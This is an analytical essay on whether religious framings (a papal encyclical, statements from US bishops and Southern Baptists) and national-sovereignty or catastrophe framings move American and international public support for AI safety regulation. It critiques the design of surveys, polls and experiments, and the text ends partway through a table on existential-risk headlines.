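Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence (*Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). Leo signed it on May 15, 2026, and the Vatican released it ten days later.

Leo XIV chose to sign *Magnifica Humanitas* on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical responding to the industrial revolution. Leo XIII defended private property, but he also argued that workers should earn a living wage and may form associations, and that the state has a duty to protect them. Two days after his election in May 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had taken his name mainly because of *Rerum Novarum*, and he described AI as part of another industrial revolution. *Magnifica Humanitas* therefore belongs to a tradition in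 which the Church accepts that governments may regulate employers to protect workers. In it, Leo XIV called for robust regulation of AI, according to the Associated Press article *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026).

The dignity argument is roughly that human beings have their worth because they bear God's image. That worth doesn't depend on how intelligent or productive they are, so a machine that outperforms them doesn't acquire it or take it away. The people who build and sell such machines therefore have duties to everyone the machines affect, and public authorities may enforce those duties. Archbishop Paul Coakley, the president of the US bishops' conference, expressed the first part when he called AI "a faint reflection of human intelligence, which is created by God."

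The argument from human dignity doesn't require anyone to believe that AI could cause extinction, as doom framing does, and unlike the charge of idolatry, it can lead to a demand for legislation. Its weakness is that it could justify very different measures, from a ban on superintelligence to a law that only requires companies to label chatbots.

The US bishops have moved from principles toward lobbying. In June 2025, several committee chairmen of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) sent Congress a letter of ethical principles and policy recommendations (USCCB, *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity*). That September, Borys Gudziak, the Ukrainian Catholic archbishop of Philadelphia, who chaired the conference's committee on domestic justice, wrote in a message about AI and work that technology should enrich "the sacredness and dignity of human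 labor" (Gudziak, 2025, *Labor Day Statement 2025*).

A year later the bishops created a task force on AI and human dignity. On September 16, 2026, their administrative committee met representatives of technology firms. Over a dozen bishops then went to Capitol Hill to ask members of Congress for "meaningful safety guardrails" and for legislation to protect children online, according to the USCCB's *U.S. Bishops' Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The task force's remit covers workers, families, religious liberty and democratic institutions. Its chairman is Bishop Oscar Cantú, whose diocese of San Jose includes much of Silicon Valley. Cantú acknowledged in a conference video that bishops "don't know much" about technology but said they were learning quickly.

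In November Cantú told the full conference that the task force would help lobby for "clear guardrails on the development and use of AI" and would keep advocating for workers. The bishops also changed their investment guidelines, which other Catholic institutions use. According to the Associated Press, the conference will not invest in companies whose AI fails to safeguard human dignity, and it will encourage companies to support workers who lose their jobs to automation. These decisions could affect AI companies, but they are weak evidence about how moral framing affects public opinion, because bishops can lobby and sell shares without persuading parishioners.

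### Southern Baptist statements

Southern Baptists took up AI before most other churches. The Baptist Paper describes a 2019 statement of principles from the denomination's Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, signed by more than 70 faith leaders, as the first faith-based statement on AI ethics. In 2023, the Southern Baptist Convention's messengers (delegates from local churches) adopted a resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, which declared that human dignity must be central to any regulation of AI. It also called on government and industry leaders to develop, regulate and use these technologies with great care. The resolution endorses regulation in principle but doesn't favor any particular safety rule, and Southern Baptist resolutions do not bind local churches.

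The Baptist and Catholic arguments both start from the belief that people are made in the image of God, but they differ in how they support framing AI risk as a labor issue. The Baptist messengers said that people's intrinsic value is "not rooted in what we do or contribute to society." On this view, a person who loses a job to AI loses income, and perhaps a calling, but none of their worth. Catholic teaching agrees but also treats work itself as sacred, so mass unemployment would be a moral injury even if the government replaced everyone's wages. A labor message that borrows the Catholic bishops' language may therefore sound less natural in a Baptist church, although Baptists do worry about jobs.

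In November 2026, messengers to the Alabama Baptist convention adopted a resolution on AI that warned about job loss, deception and reliance on chatbots, and described church fellowship as irreplaceable. They also urged oversight, according to The Alabama Baptist's summary, *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026), but "oversight" could mean a federal agency, a human checking a machine's output or a parent looking at a child's phone.

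Much of the recent Baptist discussion of AI has been about church life. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, held its national meeting in June 2026, about two weeks after the Vatican released the pope's call for regulation. Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026) lists the 11 resolutions adopted there, none of which was about AI rules. In the closest one, messengers affirmed the responsible use of digital tools in ministry and insisted that these tools could not replace the physically gathered church. They had little time to respond to the pope's call, and their agenda may have been full. Still, an advocate who counts Southern Baptists as part of a coalition for safety rules is relying mostly on a general statement from 2023.

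### The Institute for Family Studies survey

The Institute for Family Studies, a Virginia think tank focused on marriage and family life, tested one of the pope's statements on voters without telling them it was his. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people. They drew one national sample and larger samples from five states they classed as Republican (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah) and one they classed as contested (Michigan).

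Respondents read five statements in random order and without the speakers' names. Leo's came from a message to AI developers in November 2025, six months before the encyclical. The others came from Republican Senator Josh Hawley, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Andreessen, and David Sacks, the investor who advised Trump on AI.

| Speaker, not named to respondents | Key wording | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
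| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work" | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI is "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" | 44% |
| Sam Altman | With AI, "the future can be vastly better than the present" | 38% |
| David Sacks | The US must "do everything we can to help our companies win" | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is "a moral obligation that we have to ourselves, to our children" | 32% |

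Leo added that AI systems should reflect "justice, solidarity, and a genuine reverence for life." Hawley combined labor framing with populist sovereignty framing, also accusing AI of "operating to install a rich and powerful elite." Sacks wanted "a lot of red tape" removed. Andreessen said AI may be the best thing civilization has ever created.

The two versions of salvation framing differed more in how many respondents disagreed than in how many agreed. Eighteen percent disagreed with Altman's statement, which promised faster scientific progress. Thirty-one percent disagreed with Andreessen's, almost as many as agreed with it. Toscano and Stone think this is because voters like hearing about science and dislike being told that they have a duty to develop AI. They may be right, but Andreessen also ranked AI above electricity, and a respondent could have rejected that comparison without objecting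 to the rest.

The pope's lead offers little evidence about religious persuasion. The quoted passage doesn't mention God, the Church or a law. In it, the pope asks developers to be conscientious, which few people would oppose and which an AI company could publicly endorse. Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans agree with statements that call for robust protections against AI, but none of the five statements calls for any. Only Sacks's contains a policy, which is deregulation. Hawley's 44 percent is arguably the more striking figure, because his statement is much harsher. He accused AI of undermining America, and people who only wanted it tested could reasonably have disagreed.

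The results also don't show whether reading the statements changed support for safety rules, because every respondent saw all five and no comparison group answered questions about the rules without reading the statements first. Someone who agreed with Leo may have favored strict regulation for years, or may have opposed it both before and after reading his statement. The institute's charts don't break down agreement with the statements by party, or any result by religion.

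### Liability, preemption and votes

The survey has better evidence about the rules themselves. About 80 percent of respondents wanted Congress to hold AI companies legally liable for harms to children. Sixty-two percent would let states make rules for how businesses and households use AI, and 76 percent wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI. Toscano and Stone found strong support for regulation among both Republican-aligned and Democratic-aligned voters. They counted 2024 Trump voters and conservative nonvoters as Republican-aligned.

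They also asked voters when companies should face "major financial fines or penalties." Seventy percent supported penalties if AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70 percent if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69 percent if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support fell to 58 percent for a major error in a legal case and 43 percent for incorrect study help. Support for liability apparently didn't depend on harm to a child, since almost as many voters would penalize a company for a loss of human control. In most of these cases, support in the six states was a few points above the national figure.

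The survey included a randomized experiment. Each respondent considered a Democratic or Republican candidate for Congress who supported one of three policies: liability for harms to children, limits on state AI laws, or faster permits for power plants to supply data centers. Respondents then said whether this position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best, including among Republican-aligned voters. In the 16 states where he did worst, Republican-aligned voters favored Republican candidates who supported preemption, which contradicts the report's claim that "there are absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners."

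The contrast between red and blue states is less certain than the result on liability. Toscano and Stone sorted all the states into three groups only after noticing that Republicans in their six states differed from Republicans elsewhere. If respondents had been spread evenly, each combination of candidate, position, voter alignment and state group would have contained about 170 people. If 30 percent of a group that size were more likely to vote for the candidate and 30 percent were less likely, the net score could vary by chance by about 12 points in either direction. The blue-state groups were probably smaller than average, because none of the six extra samples came from blue states. Toscano and Stone advise taking reports of vote-switching "with a grain of salt."

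The institute had publicly warned against preemption several times before it ran the survey, and all three of its 2025 polls on the subject had found majorities opposed to preemption. Toscano and Stone say they designed every question to be as neutral as possible. As evidence they mention respondents who complained that the survey favored AI, but these were a few people who felt strongly enough to write a comment, so their complaints don't tell us much. The published wording of the liability scenarios is better evidence, and it looks reasonably neutral, although asking about harms to children was likely to produce high support.

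Among registered voters with children at home, 38 percent worried about what AI would mean for their children's job prospects, while 26 percent worried about passing on their religious practice. This is some evidence against the view that religion drives concern about AI.

### Whether religion matters apart from party

Most Protestant churchgoers are concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. In a poll that The Baptist Paper reported in 2026, 28 percent said they weren't concerned and 11 percent weren't sure, which leaves about 61 percent who were. They might want better sermons on technology, or guidelines for pastors who write sermons with chatbots, but they won't necessarily favor liability or testing rules for AI.

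A poll about safety rules could mislead if it compared religious groups without considering party. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government has done "too little" to regulate AI. Suppose the members of two churches answered at the same rates as others in their parties. If one church were 80 percent Republican and 20 percent Democratic, and the other had the reverse mix, 62.4 percent of the first and 75.6 percent of the second would say "too little." The poll would show a 13-point gap between the two churches even though religion had no effect on anyone's answer.

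Age and education can create the same false impression. In the institute's survey, college graduates were much less worried than other voters about losing their jobs to AI, so a denomination with few graduates would look more anxious for reasons unrelated to its teaching. Researchers usually correct for this with a regression that compares people of the same party, age and education who differ in religion. Neither the churchgoer poll nor the institute's survey provides that comparison, so they don't establish whether religion predicts support for AI rules independently of these factors.

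Holding party constant can also hide a church's influence. Some people are Republicans because of their church, and if the church also shaped their view of AI through the party, its effect would appear in the regression as an effect of party. Attendance is more informative than denomination here. If sermons matter, Republicans who attend church every week should differ in their views on AI from Republicans of the same denomination who rarely attend. Testing this requires a large sample. Catholics are roughly a fifth of American adults, so a survey of 1,320 people, the size of Annenberg's, would include only about 260 Catholics, and far fewer who attend Mass every week and vote Republican.

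### Popes as messengers

Studies of an earlier encyclical give mixed evidence on whether a pope can move public opinion. Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, on the environment, in June 2015. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) compared national surveys from before and after the encyclical's release and found no general rise in concern about climate change. Liberals and conservatives who had heard of it were further apart on the issue than those who hadn't, and conservatives who knew of it tended to rate the pope as less credible on the subject. Part of this pattern may arise because people who follow politics closely are more likely both to hear about an encyclical and to hold polarized views.

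In an experiment reported in *Brief exposure to Pope Francis heightens moral beliefs about climate change* (2017), Schuldt, Pearson and colleagues showed a photograph of Francis to a random part of a national sample. Those who saw it were more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue. But this belief was measured moments later, and people can regard something as a moral issue without supporting a law about it.

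Climate change had divided the parties for years before Francis wrote about it, so conservatives had a reason to discount him. Leo wrote about AI while majorities of both parties still favored regulation. Republicans who read his encyclical had less reason to see it as support for the other side, so it could have more effect than *Laudato Si'* did. It could also have less effect, because Leo was asking for what most people already supported.

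The institute could have measured the effect of the messenger at almost no cost by having Toscano and Stone show the pope's name to a random half of their respondents. They could have detected a change in agreement as small as about 4 points. A better test would give everyone the same argument for a particular testing law and vary whether it was attributed to the pope, an engineer or no one. Researchers would need around 13,600 people to detect a 6-point difference between how Catholics and everyone else responded.

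Polls after the encyclical show no obvious jump in support for regulation. Annenberg happened to interview the same people before its release, in spring, and after it, in summer, and the small rises were within the range of chance in both parties. This rules out a very large effect on the country as a whole, unless some other event cancelled it, but not a substantial effect on Catholics. If the encyclical had changed the minds of one Catholic in ten and nobody else, the national figure would have risen by only 2 points.

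## Questions that set safety against national power

Leo XIV asked for robust regulation of AI, and most Americans tell pollsters they want it too, but few pollsters ask what they would give up for it. Opponents say strict rules would reduce national power. If voters come to believe this, the majorities of 70 or 80 percent who support safety rules could prove much weaker than they appear.

Sovereignty framing, which makes AI a question of who governs, can push voters for or against safety rules. Politicians mostly use rivalry with China to argue for fewer rules and distrust of companies to argue for more. Either side can use the dispute between the states and Washington.

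### The case that strict rules would help China

In an essay opposing AI safety regulation, Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI," according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War." Later that year, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, applied the same idea to legislation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him saying that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations."

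People who oppose AI safety rules for the sake of national power have a serious argument. They argue that advanced AI could give the country that has it a military and economic advantage that others can't easily reverse, and that American rules bind American companies but not Chinese ones. A law that delays the best American model by six months would therefore make it more likely that a Chinese developer builds a dangerous model first, under a government that Americans can't vote out, and wouldn't prevent anyone from building one.

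Whether a safety rule threatens the American lead depends on how long it delays development compared with the size of that lead. A long licensing process could use up a narrow lead, but a duty to report incidents would hardly slow anyone down. The argument also assumes that the leader stays careful while racing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a warning that racing can eliminate safety advantages and leave less time for arms-control diplomacy. Transformer adds that the race story benefits the executives who tell it, which is a good reason to check their argument but doesn't refute it.

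Many Americans think it is important for the US to lead in AI. In spring 2025, RAND, a policy research organization, asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent gave it at least a 6 and 37 percent gave it a 10. The Pew Research Center found less enthusiasm in June 2026, when it surveyed 3,488 adults using verbal answer choices instead of a numerical scale. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the US to lead, including 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats. The age gap was wider, with 56 percent of people aged 65 and over giving one of those answers, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

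Only 12 percent of Pew's respondents thought the US was ahead of China in developing AI, while 36 percent thought China was ahead and a third weren't sure. When a poll asks people whether they would risk the American lead for safety, many don't believe there is a lead to lose, so the sacrifice may seem smaller to them than the pollster intended.

### What voters choose when they have to choose

The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,299 registered voters in March 2025 for *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*. It found that 62 percent wanted the government to have strict rules "to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation," while only 20 percent preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if that meant more risk. A majority in each party chose strict rules. In the same survey, 65 percent called preserving the US lead over China a worthwhile goal,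 including 53 percent of Democrats, 61 percent of independents and 80 percent of Republicans. At least 27 percent of the voters surveyed must therefore have supported both strict rules and preserving the US lead.

The firm set those two goals directly against each other in a survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if they could mean ceding the lead to China. Republicans were more opposed than Democrats or independents, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. This is a weaker claim than the firm made about Republicans in 2025, because it would also be true of a 45 to 40 split. Naming China may have reduced Republican support for the rules, but opinion may also have changed in the year between the surveys.

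Trump voters divide more sharply. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda*, which reports a poll published in May 2026, separates those who identify with his MAGA movement from those who don't. Fifty-four percent of non-MAGA Trump voters put safe and well-regulated AI first, even if that meant China developed it faster. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42 percent choosing that option and 42 percent choosing to develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Non-MAGA Trump voters were also more likely to expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates (51 percent, compared with 42 percent of MAGA voters).

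MAGA voters may have taken the race argument from Trump, who says that the US "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world," or people who already worried about China may have been drawn to him. Another result looks more like loyalty to Trump than alarm about China. Fifty-five percent of MAGA voters said the administration had done enough to ensure that the US leads on AI, compared with 43 percent of other Trump voters, yet MAGA voters were also more willing to give up safeguards to improve the country's position.

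Few Trump voters of either sort oppose all AI rules. In Politico's poll, 13 percent said the federal government should leave AI to the market, while about three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out. The race argument seems to divide Republicans much more over how much safety to sacrifice than over whether the government should act.

### How the alternative changes the answer

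National advantage can look very popular or very unpopular, depending on the alternative. Two polls taken about five weeks apart asked voters to choose between national advantage and something else.

| Poll | National advantage | Alternative | Chose national advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News (2025), December | "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead" over China and others | "Careful development" to address risks within the US | 19% |
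| AI Policy Institute (2026), January | Keeping AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage" | "Giving AI developers the freedom to innovate" | 69% |

In the Fox News question, getting ahead of China meant going fast, whereas in the AI Policy Institute's it meant keeping technology from enemies, and going fast was the opposing position. In the institute's poll, 78 percent of Republicans and 62 percent of Democrats chose national advantage. An appeal to national strength can therefore help the case for rules among Republicans when the rules look like a defense against foreign powers. The institute found much the same when it asked separately about requiring AI developers to protect their systems from foreign governments, which 69 percent of Republicans and 68 percent of Democrats supported.

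An earlier poll by the institute, in June 2024, also linked security to the cautious option. It described a "careful controlled approach" as one that prevents the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the US. TIME reported that 75 percent of each party preferred this to moving as fast as possible to be first. The question is a fair test of one kind of caution, but respondents may have chosen the careful approach more because they feared terrorism than because they opposed moving fast.

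The Fox News question also listed no drawback to careful development. Politico's question included the possibility that China would develop AI faster, and MAGA voters split evenly. This difference in wording probably explains part of the gap between Fox's 80 percent majority for caution and Politico's even split, though the polls also covered different groups of voters.

Five months after its December question about China, Fox News (2026) asked voters, without mentioning China, whether regulation should prioritize protecting public interests, "even if it slows innovation," or promoting innovation, "even if it increases risks to the public." Voters chose protection by 80 percent to 19, almost exactly the December result, so naming China appears to have made no difference.

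But the two questions divided voters differently by age. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to prefer a careful pace when the alternative was a lead over China. In May, when the question didn't mention China, the order was reversed, with 66 percent of voters under 30 choosing to protect the public, compared with 88 percent of those 65 and over. Pew found that older Americans care much more about US leadership, so mentioning China would plausibly draw some of them toward speed. The framing may therefore have changed the coalition without changing the average. The difference may also have other causes, because Fox News interviewed different people months apart and changed other parts of the question too.

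### Why a trade-off question is not an experiment

Everyone in a trade-off poll hears the same question. If 60 percent choose safety over beating China, the poll doesn't show how many would have chosen safety if the question hadn't mentioned China. To find out, the pollster has to randomly assign respondents different versions of the question.

In May 2024, McLaughlin & Associates asked 2,000 registered voters the same question about AI development twice in one survey, published as America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024). At first, 66 percent wanted limits on AI development and 19 percent wanted Americans to develop it as quickly as possible. The pollsters then told respondents that slowing down "could lead to China and the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader," and asked which was the greater risk and how far they trusted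 the party to comply with international limits. When the pollsters repeated the opening question, support for limits had fallen to 50 percent and support for speed had risen to 33 percent.

Support for limits fell from 66 to 50 percent among Republicans and from 64 to 50 percent among Democrats, so the questions about China seem to have moved the two parties almost equally. This fits Coppock's view that information moves people in parallel, and it would mean that talk of China lowers support for rules without making the issue more partisan. The real effect is probably smaller, though. Respondents had just answered two pointed questions about China, and people who are asked the same question again a few minutes later may guess that they are supposed to reconsider. The survey had no control group that answered twice without hearing about China, and respondents did not hear the opposing case.

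People who hear both sides may be less easily moved. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025 and found them receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities of both parties still favored all five domestic AI rules in the survey, which Congress was considering at the time.

Researchers did run a randomized test of race messages in the late 2010s, long before the current argument over safety rules. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes how every respondent first read that an AI arms race between the US and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

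- an appeal to invest heavily and stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a National Security Council official
- a warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk
- a similar warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people

The researchers asked whether the US should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The appeal to stay ahead had little effect on the answers. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent.

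The result is some evidence that Americans don't automatically rally to a race message. But the comparison group had already read about an arms race, so the nationalist article added less new information, and neither outcome measured support for domestic safety rules. The most useful finding for later pollsters may be that support for cooperating with China was almost unrelated to support for more military AI, with a correlation of -0.05. A poll that made people choose between the two would have created a conflict that many of them didn't feel.

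A modern version would be cheap to run. Change Research could have asked half of its 2,702 voters in April 2026 about stricter rules alone and the other half about stricter rules that might cede the lead to China. Under the assumptions used earlier for a yes-or-no question, a sample that size can detect an effect of about 5 points. But if Democrats and Republicans each made up 40 percent of the sample, the effect would have to differ between them by about 12 points for the poll to detect the difference reliably.

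### States against Washington

Republican politicians have taken both sides of the argument over state and federal authority. When Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee opposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, she said that Congress couldn't "block states from standing in the gap to protect vulnerable Americans" until it passed a national law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah whose AI safety bill the White House opposed, complained to Politico about an "unelected federal bureaucrat" who discouraged states from dealing with problems in their own communities. Both were defending the right of local representatives to decide, an argument more familiar to a conservative audience than a defense of regulation in general.

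Their voters don't seem to share their enthusiasm for state rules. In the Politico poll, 59 percent of Trump voters said the federal government should set the rules for AI, and 24 percent preferred the states. Among Harris voters, the split was 51 percent to 27. Republicans control the federal government, which may explain some of the difference.

Small changes in wording may tip Republicans from one side to the other. The AI Policy Institute asked the 2,830 likely voters in its January survey about state rules in two ways. When the choice was between letting states set their own rules and not allowing them to regulate AI, Republicans favored the states by 45 percent to 41. When the alternative was to have federal law override state AI laws, they favored the federal government by 45 to 42. Democrats favored the states by a wide margin both times. The Republican shift is small enough to be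 noise, but a campaign would still have reason to report only the version that suited it.

Groups with a stake in the outcome go further. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), from a technology trade association, reports that 75 percent of voters want a single national policy on AI development. A month later Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, told Democrats that a bill to prevent states from regulating AI was "primarily being proposed by Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress." Seventy percent of them wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it. The results don't conflict, because a Democrat can want a single national policy but not Trump's. However, TechNet's figure doesn't show whether the national policy would be strict. Demand Progress didn't ask anyone its question without mentioning Trump and Republicans, so its result doesn't show how many of those Democrats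 objected to preempting state rules and how many to Trump.

### The public against the companies

Distrust of AI companies is the version of sovereignty framing that most clearly favors rules, and it works well with Republicans. In May 2026, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that advocates AI safeguards. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 82 percent agreed that Big Tech companies building powerful AI "should not be allowed to police themselves." Given three options, 71 percent wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17 percent preferred voluntary testing by companies, and 12 percent wanted neither.

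The group also asked respondents to choose between two members of Trump's circle. Seventy-one percent sided with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who promised to "make sure that things stay safe," and 12 percent with David Sacks, who wanted to "let the private sector cook." Putting a Trump ally on each side was a good way to keep party loyalty from deciding the answer. But Bessent's statement doesn't commit the government to any specific action, and few people would object to things staying safe.

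Voters want companies to share responsibility for regulating AI. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, 54 percent said the tech industry should have a great deal of that responsibility, compared with 51 percent for the federal government and 39 percent for state governments. The next month, voters rated Big Tech a greater threat to the country than the government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. Some people may trust companies to understand their own products. Others probably took "responsibility" to mean a duty that companies should have to meet, which is an argument for regulating them.

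In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 58 percent of 6,594 respondents gave priority to helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limited tech companies' profits. Twenty percent preferred incentives for the US to outcompete the world, even if companies profited "while eliminating jobs." Trump voters favored helping workers by 50 percent to 24 and Harris voters by 67 to 15. Neither option involved safety rules, and because the second combined national competition with corporate profits and layoffs, its 20 percent is a poor measure of how much people care about national power.

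### The seven-country experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg posed trade-offs more fairly in their conjoint experiment by varying the features of each proposal at random. Respondents first read short, balanced descriptions of AI's possible benefits and harms in the workplace, policing and warfare. They then compared three pairs of proposals for each area, for a total of 256,302 proposals across all respondents.

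The 56 percent win rate for proposals that put safety first understates people's preference for safety, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, safety beat innovation by roughly 60 percent to 40, still much closer than the 80 to 19 in the Fox News polls. The respondents came from seven countries, and about 39 percent of them failed a demanding attention check, which would push the results closer to an even split. But the experiment also gave people other features to weigh, as a real bill does.

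The preference for safety was about equally strong for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. That is surprising if people think mainly in terms of national power, because a safety rule for military AI seems the most likely to help an enemy. Respondents had read about AI's possible battlefield advantages before they chose, but not that any particular country would gain those advantages if their own country held back, so the experiment doesn't directly test the race argument.

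Other preferences depended more on where AI was used. People preferred that governments rather than technology firms make the rules in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference in the workplace. They slightly favored international over national rules in the workplace and policing, and favored them more strongly in warfare, where one country's weapons threaten its neighbors.

| Country | Safety or innovation | National or international rules |
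|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety, strongly | No clear preference |
| China | Leaned to safety, but within the range of chance | National |
| United Kingdom and Germany | Safety, strongly | International |
| Brazil and South Africa | Safety | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | International |

The United States and China, the two countries in the race, were the only ones where people didn't prefer international rules. Americans still wanted safety about as strongly as the British and the Germans did. Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than anyone else that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 on a 7-point scale against 5.4 for Americans. That weakens the argument, open to someone who believes in the race, that the Chinese result on safety is a warning that the rival's public insists less on it.

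The preference for international rules was small, averaging about 3 percentage points across the seven countries. It was also almost 3 points stronger in the area respondents considered last than in the one they considered first, so it wasn't a firm conviction. The preference for safety showed no clear change with the order of topics.

In Europe, sovereignty arguments about AI are often about "digital sovereignty," meaning control over the data, computers and software a society depends on. Such arguments could build support for safety rules, because the rules would bind American companies selling to Europeans. They could also weaken support if Europeans came to think the rules were keeping their own companies small. The British and German results make a purely national approach look unpopular. But a German may think of European Union law as international, and Lundgren and Tallberg didn't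 mention dependence on foreign technology, so their results can't show how Europeans would respond to an appeal to digital sovereignty.

### International agreements

Democrats and Republicans in the US mostly agree about domestic AI rules but disagree about whether to coordinate them with other countries. In May 2026, 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans told Fox News that regulation should put the public interest ahead of innovation. When the pollsters asked whether the US should coordinate its AI regulations with other countries or act independently, six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence, according to Balara. The party gap was 6 points on the first question and about 20 on the second, where the overall result was 51 to 49.

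This could explain why Americans in the seven-country experiment seemed to have no preference about international rules. If Democrats and Republicans had opposite preferences, the average would be close to zero even though few people were indifferent. Lundgren and Tallberg found no difference between left and right, but they classified people by their views on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, which don't capture attitudes to sovereignty well. People who supported international cooperation even if it meant giving up some national sovereignty did favor international rules more strongly.

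Republicans are also less likely to trust that China would keep an agreement. In the May 2024 survey for America's New Majority Project, 82 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI. But people who doubt that China would comply may still want an agreement. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unconstrained. Most of them wanted a binding international agreement for that reason.

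A specific agreement can also be more popular than cooperation in general. In the University of Maryland survey, a majority of each party favored a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

Presenting an agreement as an American victory changed Republican answers the most. A week before the Fox News poll, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Republican voters to imagine Trump sitting down with China's leaders to "force them to agree to American rules." The agreement would stop terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons, keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons and ensure that the US set the global standard. Seventy-seven percent supported negotiating it and 9 percent were opposed. If both polls represent Republicans reasonably well, more than a third of them would both prefer to act independently and back this negotiation.

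Their answers may be consistent, because "coordinate" may suggest that foreigners get a say in American law, while the imagined deal gives Americans a say in China's. The advocacy group's question also combined Trump, terrorism and nuclear weapons, so we can't tell which of them persuaded people. The group didn't ask Democrats, who might like the limits on weapons but still refuse to support a deal described as Trump's triumph. If enough of them refused, the wording would win Republicans for an international agreement but lose some of the Democrats who already wanted one.

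## Experiments on catastrophe and promise

Several research teams have run randomized experiments on the two most familiar stories about AI: that it may end in catastrophe, and that it will make life better. The teams have learned more about how these stories change beliefs about AI than about their effect on support for rules.

### Headlines about existential risk

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the largest test of doom framing. It reports three preregistered online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

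Participants in the main treatment groups read five headlines, each with the opening lines of a news story. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

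People who read the existential headlines became more likely to think AI could cause that kind of catastrophe. On a five-point scale, their average rating was 0.28 points above the control group's in the first experiment and 0.25 points above it in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the difference was 0.31 points and was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four of that many would look significant by chance at the usual threshold.

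Present harms still worried people more. Participants in the third experiment rated existential risks as less likely than present harms, but about equally significant if they happened. Perhaps many participants weren't picturing human extinction, since people who were would probably rate it as worse than biased software.

### The distraction claim

Critics of doom framing often say it distracts people from harms AI is already causing. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today," a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The critics assume that attention is limited, so concern about extinction reduces concern about discrimination or deepfakes. Some add that this suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a speculative future than their current products. If the critics are right, doom framing could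 cause the coalition for safety rules to lose some members, because people who care mainly about present harms would find fewer others who shared their concern.

Hoes and Gilardi tested this by checking whether the existential headlines lowered people's ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | Significant after correction? |
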